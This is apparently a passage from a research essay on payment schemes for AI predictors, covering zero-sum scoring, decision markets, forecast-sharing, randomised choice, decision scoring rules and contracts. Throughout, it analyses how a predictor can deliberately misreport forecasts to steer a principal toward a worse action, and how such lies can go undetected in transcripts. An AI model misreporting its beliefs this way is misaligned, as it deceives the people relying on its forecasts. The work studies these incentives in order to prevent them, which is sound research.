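A principal will rarely have that many outcomes for an action it seldom takes. But it can calculate the squared difference between the two reports for every action in advance, without any outcomes. This difference shows how much a confident predictor expects to win, though not which predictor is right. The principal should collect these reports on questions where no decision depends on the answers, since a predictor that is already steering the principal's decisions won't report its beliefs. The principal should also check that both models will answer, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some political questions in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

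### Pairing each model with its own copy

A principal who wants different opinions can score each model against a copy of itself instead of against other models. A reader of Hudson's post suggested duplicating each trader in a market of automated traders and making the two duplicates' joint earnings zero-sum. The same idea works for predictors. The principal runs two copies of model X and two of model Y, rewards each copy only for outscoring the other copy of the same model, and uses all four reports to decide.

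If every copy reports its belief and treats its twin's report as fixed, none can gain by steering, because each judges its twin to be as accurate as itself on every action. This is true however much X and Y disagree. In the table, X would no longer profit from Y's error on B, because Y's score would not affect X's payment.

The design requires twice as many model runs, and the principal must still decide what to do when X and Y honestly disagree. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but there may be worse equilibria. For example, if the principal averages all four reports, a single copy may be unable to undo a lie that its twin is also telling, as happened with three predictors under mean-max.

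## Letting the predictors share what they know

Scoring a model against its own copy removes the gap between the two scores, but it gives neither model any new information. If one predictor has read a file that its rival hasn't, a more direct remedy is to let the two see each other's forecasts and revise their own. Hudson conjectures that this can work for predictors that share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence, and then each receive some private information. The conjecture is that, under some combination of scoring rule and decision rule, predictors that repeatedly publish their forecasts end up with the same beliefs, and that those beliefs make the best use of their combined information.

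Hudson has not proved this. It is hard to prove because a predictor might publish a false forecast early so that its rival draws the wrong conclusion and makes a bigger mistake later. Economists have proved many results about people who exchange forecasts, honestly or strategically, but mostly for forecasts that don't affect any decision.

### How honest predictors come to agree

Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

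Aumann's theorem leaves open how two people would reach that point. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that they can get there by taking turns announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear, provided that each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information. For any number of steps $n$, there is a case in which the two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for $n-1$ steps and then agree. A principal who ends the exchange because the probabilities have stopped changing may therefore end it too early.

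A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, picked at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both believe there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads.

Abigail announces 90%. Benjamin infers that she saw heads too, but she may have seen the same flip as he did, in which case her report adds nothing. Allowing for both possibilities, he moves to

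$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.81}{(0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.81) + (0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.01)} \approx 0.94.$$

Abigail hears this, works out that he also saw heads, and moves to 94% as well. Speaking improved their forecast even though they already agreed. But if they had told each other which flip they saw, they would have ended up at 90% for the same flip or 98.8% for different flips.

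### Agreement without shared knowledge

Predictors can also agree completely while learning nothing from each other. Suppose a treatment works if a patient's two blood tests give the same result, and fails if they differ. Each test is equally likely to be positive or negative, and each predictor sees only one of them. Whatever the result, each predictor gives the treatment a 50% chance of working. Sharing these forecasts changes neither one, although together the predictors know whether the treatment will work. If another treatment works 60% of the time, the principal always chooses that one, even for the half of patients whom the first treatment would certainly help.

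The example is a version of one that *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) takes from the 1982 paper. It depends on each test being exactly as likely to come back positive as negative. If each test came back positive 51% of the time, a predictor would report 51% after a positive result and 49% after a negative one, so its report would reveal the result. Such cases are rare in the sense that they need this exact balance. In practice, though, a predictor that rounds its forecasts to the nearest five percentage points would report 50% either way, which would hide the result again.

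The principal can get around this by asking a more detailed question. If it asks for the chance that both tests are positive, a predictor that saw a negative result must say zero, and one that saw a positive result says about 50%.

A more serious problem is that AI predictors may not know what kind of evidence their competitors have. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, consider a hypothesis and two alternatives, all equally likely at first. One expert has ruled out one alternative and a second has ruled out the other, so the hypothesis must be true. Each expert honestly reports 50%. Each can then tell that the other has ruled out something that had a one-in-three chance, but not what it was. If they assume their discoveries are different, they both move to 100%. If they assume their discoveries are the same, they stay at 50%. If they think any degree of overlap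 is equally likely, they settle on 69%.

Two language models that have searched the web separately are in much the same position, since you can't tell from a forecast of 50% which pages a model has read. Osipov and Osipov therefore want experts to share the evidence itself, through a chat attached to a play-money market. They cite an experiment where people had to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. Participants failed to pool their information in half of the cases when they could learn from each other only through market prices, but the final price closely matched the right probability every time when all the information was public.

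A principal who runs both predictors may not need a market to get them to share information. The principal can record which documents each model retrieved and give those documents to the other. But the models may also have private information from their training, which the record would not include.

### Paying for each improvement

These examples assume that the experts tell the truth. To find out whether they would want to, economists usually study sequential market scoring, which Robin Hanson introduced for prediction markets. The market opens with a public estimate, and each trader in turn can revise it and is paid for any improvement in accuracy, as in the earlier example of the two developers. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the operator pays only for the total improvement from the opening estimate to the last one. Ostrovsky mentions that Ford, Chevron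 and General Electric used markets of this kind internally.

Ostrovsky proved that such a market can pool its traders' information even if they are all trying to outwit each other. The result assumes finitely many traders who share a common prior and can revise the estimate any number of times before the market closes. In every equilibrium, the estimate approaches the value the traders would reach by pooling their information, if the question is "separable". Roughly, this means that as long as any uncertainty about the answer remains, at least one trader might know something that would improve the estimate. The blood-test question fails this condition, while the question of whether both tests are positive meets it.

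The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who sees every estimate and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settle while there is still doubt about the answer, separability guarantees that some trader could expect to profit by revising the estimate, and that this profit doesn't shrink to zero over the rounds. A trader who never takes it isn't maximising its earnings, so the market can't be in equilibrium.

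This is the closest thing to a proof of Hudson's conjecture, but it has gaps even for ordinary markets. Ostrovsky left open whether an equilibrium always exists when early and late revisions count equally. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in what traders privately know can make a separable question non-separable. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment, that pooling can fail when some traders have only imprecise probabilities and dislike that imprecision. The opening estimate, made by someone who knows nothing, can then affect how much information gets pooled.

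### When it pays to wait or mislead

Ostrovsky's theorem concerns the final estimate, but traders may hide or distort what they know before then. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example. Each clue about an unknown number is either too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal probability. One clue isn't enough to find the number, but anyone who has one of each kind can average them to get the exact number. An expert receives a private clue on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday.

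If the expert reveals the first clue on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of being able to work out the number on Monday, and the expert has only a 25% chance of being the one to announce it on Tuesday. If the expert says nothing until Tuesday, the expert's chance rises to 75%. The expert therefore does better by waiting under the log score and most other scores that reward an exact answer enough.

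Whether traders wait depends on how their information relates to what other traders know. As Ban explains, Chen and Waggoner (2016) showed that traders report honestly and as early as possible when their information is a substitute for other people's, meaning it loses value once the others have reported. When the information is complementary, as in the example of the clues, they report honestly but as late as possible. In intermediate cases, they may lie. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) found that the log score gives traders a reason to report honestly at once if their signals are independent given the outcome.

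Ban worked out the case in which two traders' signals follow a joint normal distribution and one trader reports both before and after the other. Under the log score, reporting honestly right away is best if the correlation between the signals is low, but not if it is strongly positive or strongly negative. Under the quadratic score, repeated forecasts are never honest. This is a problem for a principal with unequal predictors, because the quadratic score, unlike the log score, limits what the stronger predictor can gain from a single confident error.

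Ban's remedy is to make late forecasts count for less. A simple calculation from the definitions shows why this could also help under zero-sum scoring. Suppose the action is already settled and the predictors report twice. The weaker one starts with an error of $e$, trusts its rival, and copies the rival's first report in the second round. The stronger one misreports by $d$ in the first round and tells the truth in the second. If the two rounds have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the stronger predictor expects

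$$w_1(e^2 - d^2) + w_2 d^2 = w_1 e^2 + (w_2 - w_1)d^2.$$

If only the final reports count, the stronger predictor should tell the biggest lie it can in the first round. If both rounds count equally, lying makes no difference, because it gains in the second round exactly what it lost in the first. It has a reason to be honest only if the first round counts for more. When the weaker predictor also has evidence of its own, the first round may have to count for much more. Ban proves that a steep enough discount on the second round makes honesty the best strategy for normally distributed signals, unless the signals are perfectly correlated.

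### When the estimates also decide what happens

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader's expected payment for a revision is fixed once they make it, but in a decision market a later trader can void earlier forecasts by changing which action is chosen. Othman and Sandholm showed that in this setting, a fully informed trader can gain by making a worse action look best.

The previous estimate takes the place of the weaker predictor, so the earlier steering example applies unchanged. If the market correctly estimates A at 0.6 but estimates B at 0.1 when its true value is 0.5, the trader earns nothing by correcting B to 0.5 but expects to earn 0.1479 by raising it to 0.61.

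A previous estimate is in some ways even easier to beat, since it can't respond. If only the latest estimates count, the trader can also overwrite the estimate for A, much as the expert did with developer B. The trader gets the full 0.16 by lowering the estimate for A to 0.49 and telling the truth about B.

Adding a second, equally informed trader doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the second trader arrives after the first has moved B to 0.61. If it corrects B to 0.5, the principal takes A and the trader earns nothing. If it lowers B only to 0.601, the principal still takes B and the trader earns about 0.002. Any number of fully informed traders could follow, each bringing B a little closer to 0.6, and none would gain by moving B below 0.6. Hudson's scheme avoids this problem when predictors are equal because it scores each against the other, while the market scores the first trader against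 an opening estimate that is badly wrong.

Sharing forecasts could bring the same problem into a zero-sum pair. Suppose the weaker predictor believes 0.1 about B only because it hasn't seen a study that its rival has read, and it expects its rival to be honest. If the stronger predictor publishes the truth, the weaker one learns it, the principal takes A, and the stronger one earns nothing. If the stronger predictor publishes 0.61 instead, it earns $0.1479\,w_1$ in the first round. The weaker predictor then adopts 0.61, and the stronger one can keep repeating that figure. The two reports now agree, and the principal takes B based on a forecast that the stronger predictor knows is false.

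*Discounting later rounds doesn't remove this incentive.* Discounting can make honesty the best policy when the action is settled, but here honesty changes the action to one that gives the stronger predictor no reward, so lying benefits it for any positive $w_1$. If the weaker predictor were more suspicious, it might recognise that 0.61 is just enough to get B chosen and refuse to adopt that estimate. But it would then also doubt the stronger predictor when B's chance really is 0.61, and the two would no longer pool all their information.

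The principal may not be able to catch this by reading the exchange. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite conversation is a rational dialogue in some context. A transcript in which one predictor adopts the other's prediction at once, or neither changes its prediction for ten rounds, is therefore weak evidence unless the principal knows what each predictor had seen.

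### Can a predictor steer without knowing more?

In these examples the better-informed party steers, but *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) describes a market in which a trader who knows nothing can profit by steering. A firm is deciding whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and its manager watches the share price for clues. A speculator may have learned which it is, but nobody else knows whether the speculator has. If the speculator sells, the manager may take this as bad news and cancel the project.

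An uninformed speculator can exploit this by selling borrowed shares, which it must later return. It sells twice, and the price falls. The manager then cancels a project that was worth pursuing on average, which lowers the value of the shares, so the speculator can buy shares to return for less than it received. Part of its profit comes from knowing that it has no useful information, because the early price includes the value of information that trading might reveal.

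Suppose the project would gain the firm \$3 million if good and lose it \$2 million if bad, and there is a 50% chance that the speculator is informed. In the equilibrium that Goldstein and Guembel describe, an uninformed speculator sells in the first round more than 80% of the time. When it does, the firm's expected gain is about \$56,000, compared with \$167,000 when it stays out of the first round. (Simply investing would be worth \$500,000 on average, but random trades by other people also mislead the manager.)

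The trick works only if the speculator is likely enough to have been informed. With these figures, the manager cancels after a sale only if that chance is above one in three. The trick also works only for selling, because an uninformed speculator who bought shares and pushed the firm into a bad investment would lower the value of those shares.

The comparison is loose because predictors have no shares to sell, but it suggests that steering a decision requires credibility and a stake in it, and a weaker predictor can have both. Suppose both predictors know that A succeeds 60% of the time, and only the stronger one knows that B succeeds 90% of the time. The weaker one's honest report for B would be 50%. If the principal averages honest reports, it takes B and the weaker predictor loses 0.16. If the weaker predictor instead reports 0% for B, the average for B falls to 45% and the principal takes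 A. The weaker predictor then loses nothing, because it knows as much about A as the stronger one does, but the principal's chance of success is 30 percentage points lower than it would have been with B.

This doesn't work under optimistic-max, because the principal ignores the unfavourable report. Goldstein and Guembel suggest something similar for the firm, which could commit to investing after moderately bad signals and cancelling only after very bad ones. The firm would then sometimes go ahead with projects it had good reason to cancel.

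### What a proof would still need

Ostrovsky's argument requires that some trader can always profit by correcting an error. This fails in the decision market, where everyone may know that B's estimate is too high, yet correcting it fully would change the action and remove the profit. A proof of Hudson's conjecture would need either a decision rule that prevents this or an argument that someone else always gains by making the correction. It would also need a version of separability for forecasts about several actions, where a predictor's report on one action may reveal what it knows about another.

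Zero-sum scoring also lacks a subsidy for sharing information. In Ostrovsky's market, the operator subsidises traders for improving the estimate, and without some source of profit they wouldn't trade. Under zero-sum scoring, a predictor that shares its evidence just gives away its advantage. Ban considers a more generous scheme that gives every predictor the accuracy score of the final forecast. They all then want that forecast to be right, so they share what they know. But if the forecast also determines the action, they all want an action whose outcome is easy to predict, and together they behave like the lone predictor that zero-sum scoring was supposed to replace. Hudson's uniqueness theorem covers only a single round of reports, but it suggests that a subsidy will be hard to add to a symmetric scheme without bringing back this incentive.

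Even a complete proof would cover only predictors with a common prior. *Carroll Mechanisms* similarly concludes that markets that pay out without the true answer ever being revealed need a common prior to be truthful. A difference in capability can break that assumption. If the weaker predictor is sure that it has understood all the evidence, it won't take a rival's forecast of 50% as a sign that it has missed some, and it can go on believing 10% however many times the two exchange forecasts.

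## Payment schemes that tolerate unequal predictors

Where sharing forecasts fails, the principal can change the payments so that neither predictor can exploit the difference between them by steering the principal's decision. Hudson's uniqueness theorem shows that no other symmetric formula does everything zero-sum scoring does, so every alternative has a drawback. The principal may have to take bad actions occasionally, treat the two predictors differently, or put a number on how good each outcome was.

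### Random choice with scaled-up scores

Chen and colleagues found a payment scheme that rewards honest reporting whatever the predictors believe. The principal chooses an action at random, giving every action a probability above zero, and divides each score by the probability of the action it took. If that probability was 0.01, the principal multiplies each score by 100.

Let $d_a$ be the probability that the principal takes action $a$ after reading the reports. As before, the stronger predictor reports $r_a$, the weaker one reports $b_a$, and the truth is $q_a$. If the principal scales zero-sum payments in this way, the stronger predictor expects

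$$\sum_a d_a \cdot \frac{1}{d_a}\big[s(r_a,q_a)-s(b_a,q_a)\big] = \sum_a \big[s(r_a,q_a)-s(b_a,q_a)\big].$$

The probabilities cancel, so the stronger predictor can't raise its payment by changing them. It controls only its own reports, and each term is highest when $r_a = q_a$. It still profits from its rival's errors, but it is paid for the accuracy gap on every action, whichever one the principal favours.

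In the running example, A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, but the weaker predictor reports only 0.1 for B. Suppose the principal takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If the stronger predictor is honest, it earns an average of 16 in the 1% of cases where the principal takes B, so its expected payment is 0.16. If it claims 0.61 for B, the principal takes B 99% of the time, but the predictor's expected payment is only 0.1479. Steering the principal to B used to raise the predictor's expected payment by 0.1479, but now lowers it by 0.0121.

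Scaling also removes the problem that private information caused. The new mechanic no longer has to allow for what the owner's choice reveals, because scaling compensates for the times she chooses something else. His expected payment is the same as if she always tried the repair, so he does best by reporting the 50% he believes.

Since neither predictor gains from the choice of action, the principal can use their reports however it likes, or even ignore the weaker predictor, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. The scheme also works with a single predictor, because the probabilities still cancel.

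### What the randomness costs

Chen and colleagues proved that a principal can't make honesty about every action strictly best unless every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the principal never takes action K, and two predictors disagree only about K's chance of success, which one puts at 20% and the other at 80%. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both, so no payment scheme can make each strictly prefer its own report.

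The principal must therefore sometimes take actions it knows are bad. With twenty actions and a minimum probability of 1% each, it takes something other than the best-looking action up to 19% of the time. Lowering the minimum requires larger payments. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss has no limit if an action's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. They suggest making the preferred action as likely as the budget allows. In a zero-sum pair, the principal's payments cancel, but the losing predictor must bear the loss.

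Large, rare payments are also hard to learn from. In the running example, the honest stronger predictor earns 56 when the principal takes B and it succeeds, loses 24 when B fails, and earns nothing the other 99% of the time. It would take about 2,900 decisions for its average payment of 0.16 to be two standard errors above zero. A reader of the 2023 post that introduced zero-sum scoring for predictors pointed out that random exploration works in training only if the rare actions come up. A probability of $10^{-40}$ satisfies the algebra, but the action would almost never occur in training, so a model couldn't learn from it.

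Hudson objects that people couldn't keep such a commitment. If an action would probably cause human extinction, nobody should take it just because a random number generator selected it. A predictor that knows this can falsely report that a good action is that dangerous, and the principal will never find out, because it won't take the action. The principal must also know its own probability of taking each action. Boeken and colleagues note that otherwise it needs an unbiased estimate of the scaling factor, and that it is unclear whether such estimates exist. A committee that reads two forecasts and then argues about them has no obvious $d_a$.

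### Can the principal randomise over acceptable actions only?

The 2023 post describes a milder version for equal predictors. The principal randomises only among actions it would be willing to take, such as those above some threshold of value. Under mild conditions on how it randomises, it gets honest predictions about all of these actions in equilibrium. It doesn't need to scale the scores, because equal predictors don't care which action it takes.

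An unequal predictor can gain by misreporting if payments aren't scaled. Suppose the principal takes the better-looking of A and B 90% of the time and the other 10%. Without scaling, the stronger predictor's expected payment is 0.016 if it reports honestly and 0.133 if it claims 0.61 for B.

Scaling removes this incentive among the acceptable actions, but the predictors can still influence which actions count as acceptable. Suppose a hospital believes the more favourable report, considers only treatments with a reported risk of death below 10%, and gives each acceptable treatment to at least 1% of patients. One treatment has a true risk of 15%, and the weaker predictor reports 40%. The stronger predictor can make the treatment acceptable by reporting 9.9%. It gains 0.0625 from its rival's error and loses 0.0026 by misreporting. Scaling makes this gain as large as if every patient received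 the treatment. A treatment can therefore be accepted even when its true risk exceeds the hospital's limit by almost as much as the weaker predictor's error about it.

The principal can prevent this by fixing the list beforehand without consulting either predictor. Chen and colleagues' argument then applies to the actions on the list, whatever the predictors believe. But this means the predictors can't help identify which actions are too dangerous to list.

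### One predictor recommends and the other predicts

Caspar Oesterheld, who led the 2023 work on scoring rules for performative predictions, proposed a simpler arrangement in a comment on the 2023 post. The first predictor recommends an action, and the second predicts what will happen if the principal takes it. The principal takes the action, observes the outcome, and pays the first predictor in proportion to how good the outcome was and the second by an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule.

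The first predictor does best by recommending the action it believes is best. The second can't change the action, so it does best by reporting its belief. Neither predictor's payment depends on the other's accuracy, so neither can exploit a difference in accuracy. Both therefore still do best by being honest, even if they have different information or one reasons much better than the other.

The principal has to follow the recommendation even if the second predictor forecasts a disaster. If the principal could veto the action after seeing the forecast, the second predictor's forecast would affect the decision again, and that predictor might have a reason to distort its forecast.

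The arrangement also fails to combine what the two predictors know, as Oesterheld acknowledged. Suppose A's chance is 0.6, but the recommender believes it is 0.3 and correctly believes that B's is 0.5. The recommender honestly recommends B, the other predictor honestly reports 0.5 for B, and neither tells the principal that A's chance is higher. If the principal knows which predictor ranks actions better, it should therefore have that one make the recommendation.

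Oesterheld suggested letting the second predictor see the first one's forecast, which is harmless because the action is already settled. Letting the recommender see the other predictor's conditional forecasts first is riskier, because the other predictor would then have the same reason as a lone predictor to lie about actions that are hard to predict.

### Judging outcomes or judging forecasts

Hudson replied that zero-sum scoring has the advantage that nobody needs to specify the principal's utility function, a numerical rating of how good each outcome is. If people could specify that function properly, they could train an AI to maximise it and skip the predictions.

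Oesterheld answered that the principal only has to say how good the actual outcome was after it occurs, so it doesn't need to write down a utility function in advance. Under zero-sum scoring, the principal never has to rate the outcome, but it has to compare whole probability distributions over outcomes before it acts. These distributions are enormous in realistic decisions, and Oesterheld thought people would judge them less accurately than single outcomes.

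Hudson thought it safer for a person to look at predicted consequences and choose an action than to let a specified utility function in effect make the choice. A person comparing distributions isn't optimising hard in any one direction, whereas a system that maximises a specified function will exploit whatever the function left out. Oesterheld responded that the principal can choose from reported distributions under either scheme, and that the predictors' incentives depend on what the principal values in both cases.

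The earlier example of the outcome worth a thousand successes supports Oesterheld's worry. But payment by outcome has its own weakness. A hospital that pays its recommender for each patient alive at discharge will get recommendations to discharge patients early, because it is paying for what it measures rather than what it wants. A stronger recommender will be better at finding differences between the two.

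After a discussion with Johannes Treutlein, a co-author of the post, Oesterheld conceded that zero-sum scoring has one clear advantage. Dividing the work requires a principal that maximises expected utility. Zero-sum scoring also works for other principals, such as one that refuses any action with more than a 1% risk of death. He didn't consider this very important, because he found maximising expected utility by far the most plausible aim.

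### Paying in shares

A decision scoring rule pays a single expert for recommending an action and forecasting its result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which of these rules keep the expert honest about both. Paying for accuracy alone doesn't keep the expert honest, because the expert then recommends whichever action is easiest to predict.

They proved that every rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project, each of which pays out in proportion to the principal's utility. For example, the principal can sell shares at a rising price, with the price of the next share, or fraction of one, equal to the number already bought. An expert who expects each share to pay $\mu$ buys until the price reaches $\mu$, so the size of the purchase reveals $\mu$. The expert's expected profit is $\mu^2/2$.

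In the running example, an expert that recommends A buys 0.6 shares and expects a payoff of 0.18. It expects 0.125 if it recommends B honestly, and 0.119 if it claims that B has a 0.61 chance. It therefore wants the principal to take A.

With this payment, the principal learns only the expected utility of the recommended action. An expert has no strict incentive to say whether an expected profit of 100 comes from a certain 100 or from an even chance of 0 or 200. Under zero-sum scoring, two predictors with equal beliefs reveal the whole distribution for the chosen action. The payment also suits only some principals. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, found that a single expert will reveal the preferred action if and only if the principal's preferences have a certain convex form, which includes maximising expected value.

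Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their result to several experts who share a prior but have different private evidence. In one scheme, each expert reports its evidence and what it would recommend for every combination of evidence the others might have. The principal uses the others' reported evidence to find each expert's recommendation, takes a majority vote, and pays everyone in shares. Honest reporting is an equilibrium however the evidence is divided among the experts.

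They also show that if an expert's evidence could support any conclusion about the actions, a truthful scheme can't let that expert profit from the project's failure, as a short seller would. Zero-sum scoring allows this. For example, a predictor that gives an action a 50% chance against a rival's 80% gains 0.39 if the action fails and loses 0.21 if it succeeds.

Where the result applies to both predictors, it leaves almost no room for zero-sum payments. Each predictor's payment must either rise with the principal's utility or not depend on it. Two payments that rise together can't add up to zero, so neither can depend on utility at all, and neither predictor has a strict reason to recommend the best action. *This is good evidence for Hudson's suspicion that no decision rule makes zero-sum scoring fully honest when predictors have private information.*

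The result is less restrictive when the principal knows what kind of information each expert has. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example of a payment scheme under which neither expert has a reason to lie. One expert has a 50% chance of learning the best action, and the other always knows what every action would lead to. If the first expert makes a recommendation, the principal follows it, pays that expert in proportion to utility, and pays the other for accuracy. If the first makes no recommendation, the second recommends an action and receives a share of the utility.

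### Contracts and auctions

A principal often doesn't know what its experts could find out, or how much effort it would take them. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for the contract with the smallest worst-case loss compared with an ideal in which the principal knows and controls everything. That contract pays each of $n$ experts $1/(n+1)$ of the profit. With two experts, each gets a third, and the principal loses at most two-thirds of the extra profit that ideal research would bring, before costs.

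This loss comes partly from the payments and partly from research that nobody does. If research would add 90 to the profit and cost one of the two experts 40, that expert's share of the gain is only 30, so it doesn't do the research. The guarantee also covers only the equilibrium that is best for the principal. There may be another in which every expert expects the others to learn nothing and so learns nothing itself. The contract also doesn't reward accurate forecasts.

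A developer training AI predictors isn't sharing out real money, so it can make each predictor's reward rise by the full amount of the principal's gain. Each would then do any research whose benefit outweighs the resources it uses, assuming the reward accounts for those resources. Both predictors have the same aim, so a difference in ability gives neither a reason to mislead the other. But this trains both to maximise the developer's measure of a good outcome, which is what Hudson wanted to avoid.

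The principal could also auction the right to decide. In a decision auction, the highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid or the second-highest bid, and receives a payment proportional to the principal's utility. A predictor that expects to achieve higher utility for the principal can bid more, so the auction selects a predictor without anyone first judging which is better.

A second-price auction for the right to choose the action can select the wrong predictor when the weaker one is overconfident. Suppose the stronger predictor correctly believes it can achieve a 60% chance of success, while the weaker one believes its favourite action has a 70% chance when the true figure is 40%. If each bids its belief, the weaker one wins, pays the other's bid of 0.6, and gets back 0.4 on average. It loses 0.2 on average, but the principal has already taken the worse action. If the predictors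 bid from limited budgets over many decisions, the overconfident one will eventually run out of money, but only after many bad decisions.

### Compensating for the accuracy gap

The stronger predictor steers the decision because it has a stake in it. Boutilier studied experts with ordinary stakes, such as a division head who forecasts demand for a product her own division would develop. If the principal knows what she gains from each possible decision, it can pay her by a proper scoring rule and deduct her gain from the decision it makes. She then has no reason to distort her forecast.

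The same idea would work for the accuracy gap if the principal knew it. In the running example, the stronger predictor's stake is 0 in A and 0.16 in B. If the principal deducts 0.16 whenever it takes B, a predictor that claims 0.61 expects $0.1479 - 0.16 = -0.0121$, so it does better by being honest.

But the gap depends on the truth, which is what the principal is asking about. If the principal guesses that the gap on B is 0.10 and deducts that amount, the stronger predictor still gains 0.0479 by steering. To prevent this, the principal has to deduct at least 0.1479, which requires knowing the weaker predictor's 40-point error to within about 1.5 points. If the principal deducts too much, the stronger predictor avoids B even when B is the better action, and if its rival also underrates B, neither predictor tells the principal that B is better.

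The principal might try to estimate the gap by deducting the squared difference between the two reports. This weakens the incentive to be accurate, even though an honest report then earns nothing on any action, which seems right. If the weaker predictor is wrong by $e$, the definitions imply that the stronger one does best on a settled action by reporting halfway between the truth and its rival's report, which earns it $e^2/2$. For example, if the truth is 60% and the weaker predictor reports 40%, the stronger one should report 50%.

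Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each stake only to within $\delta$, the expert can gain at most $2\delta$ by misreporting, or $\delta$ if the principal always deducts the same point in each stake's range, such as the midpoint. Keeping the decision policy secret also reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. These results are for events that the decision doesn't affect, such as demand for a product, so they are only a guide for conditional predictions.

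### When the stake is private

*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) shows that exact honesty is impossible if the principal doesn't know the expert's stake and asks only for a forecast. Suppose the expert might have either a low stake $\theta_L$ or a high stake $\theta_H$ in the action, whatever the expert believes. If honesty is always best for both types, the principal's choice can't depend on the forecast, however close the two stakes are.

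The argument compares the two types' expected payoffs from honesty, each plotted as a curve against the type's belief $p$. If honesty is best, each curve is convex, and its slope at $p$ is the difference between what the contract pays in the two states after a report of $p$. These payments depend on the forecast but not on the predictor's type, so the slope is the same for both types and the curves stay a constant distance apart. That distance is $(\theta_H - \theta_L)\,x(p)$, where $x(p)$ is the probability that the principal acts after a report of $p$, so $x(p)$ must be constant.

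The solution is to ask about the stake as well. In Cowgill's example, a manufacturer gains 1 from expanding its factory if demand is high and loses 1 if demand is low. A manager privately knows the chance $p$ of high demand and her own benefit $\theta$ from expansion, which lies between 0 and 1. The firm expands if $\theta + p \ge 1$, and charges her 1 if it expands and demand turns out to be low. Her expected payoff from expansion is $\theta - (1-p)$, so she wants the firm to expand exactly when it would under this rule.

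The firm doesn't always make the decision it would make if it knew $p$. A manager with a benefit of 0.8 gets the expansion when the chance of high demand is only 30%. The firm expects to lose 0.4 on the expansion but to collect 0.7 from her. Other decision rules may require an extra payment, which Cowgill calls implementation rent, to stop experts from misreporting their beliefs. The rent depends on how the rule's cutoff for $\theta$ curves as $p$ changes.

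Cowgill assumes that the stake doesn't depend on the state and that everyone eventually sees the state whichever action the principal takes. The accuracy gap isn't quite this kind of stake, because it depends on the probabilities that the predictor is reporting, and nobody sees the outcomes of untaken actions. The theorem applies more directly to a predictor that has its own preference about the decision, perhaps left over from training. Even a tiny unknown preference rules out exact honesty, but Boutilier's bounds suggest that it creates only a small incentive to lie.

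### Adding a little accuracy, or trying the action twice

Boeken and colleagues offer two ways to make accuracy payments work with a single predictor, so a rival's errors don't matter. The first pays mostly for the outcome. Suppose utility and the accuracy score both lie between 0 and 1, and the principal knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than $\Delta$. It pays

$$u + \Delta \cdot s,$$

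where $u$ is the utility obtained and $s$ is a strictly proper score for the forecast about the action taken. The predictor can't earn more than $\Delta$ from accuracy, so it never pays to give up a better action for one that is easier to predict. Once the best action is certain to be taken, the second term makes an honest forecast strictly best.

In the running example, the actions differ by 0.1, so $\Delta$ could be 0.09. Recommending A then earns at least 0.6, while recommending B earns at most $0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59$, even with a perfect accuracy score. Because the principal has ruled out near-ties between actions in advance, it learns the whole distribution for the chosen action, which shares alone can't achieve.

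If that assumption is wrong, the principal loses at most $\Delta$ in expected utility, judged by the predictor's own beliefs, because the predictor can always recommend the best action honestly and accuracy can add at most $\Delta$ to its payment for another action. A cautious principal can therefore choose a very small $\Delta$, though this also shrinks the reward for accuracy.

Boeken and colleagues' second method needs no utility function. If the principal observes several outcomes of the chosen action, it can estimate the noise that makes a lone predictor prefer easy actions, and remove it from the score. For success or failure, two trials are enough. If the forecast is $f$ and the outcomes are $y_1$ and $y_2$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, their estimate of the predictor's error reduces to

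$$(y_1 - f)(y_2 - f).$$

If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability $q$, this averages $(q-f)^2$, which is zero for an honest forecast however noisy the action is. The predictor therefore gains nothing by steering the principal towards an easy-to-predict action, but it also isn't penalised for doing so, because a lie about an untaken action still goes unscored. The scheme makes the forecast for the chosen action honest but doesn't ensure that the principal chooses the right action.

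The proof also assumes that the predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose it knows that B succeeds half the time but thinks A's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If it reports 0.6 for A, it expects a squared error of 0.04 from A and none from B, so it prefers B. The scheme removes the incentive to choose actions with predictable outcomes, but leaves an incentive to choose actions whose probabilities the predictor knows precisely. This matters most for a weaker predictor that recognizes how uncertain its estimates are.

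### The schemes compared

In the table, "honest" means that a predictor reports its own belief, which may be wrong.

| Scheme | What it requires | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice over all actions, scores divided by probability | Known probabilities above zero for every action; predictors that maximise expected payment | Honest reports about every action, whatever the rival believes | Sometimes takes bad actions; rare, very large payments |
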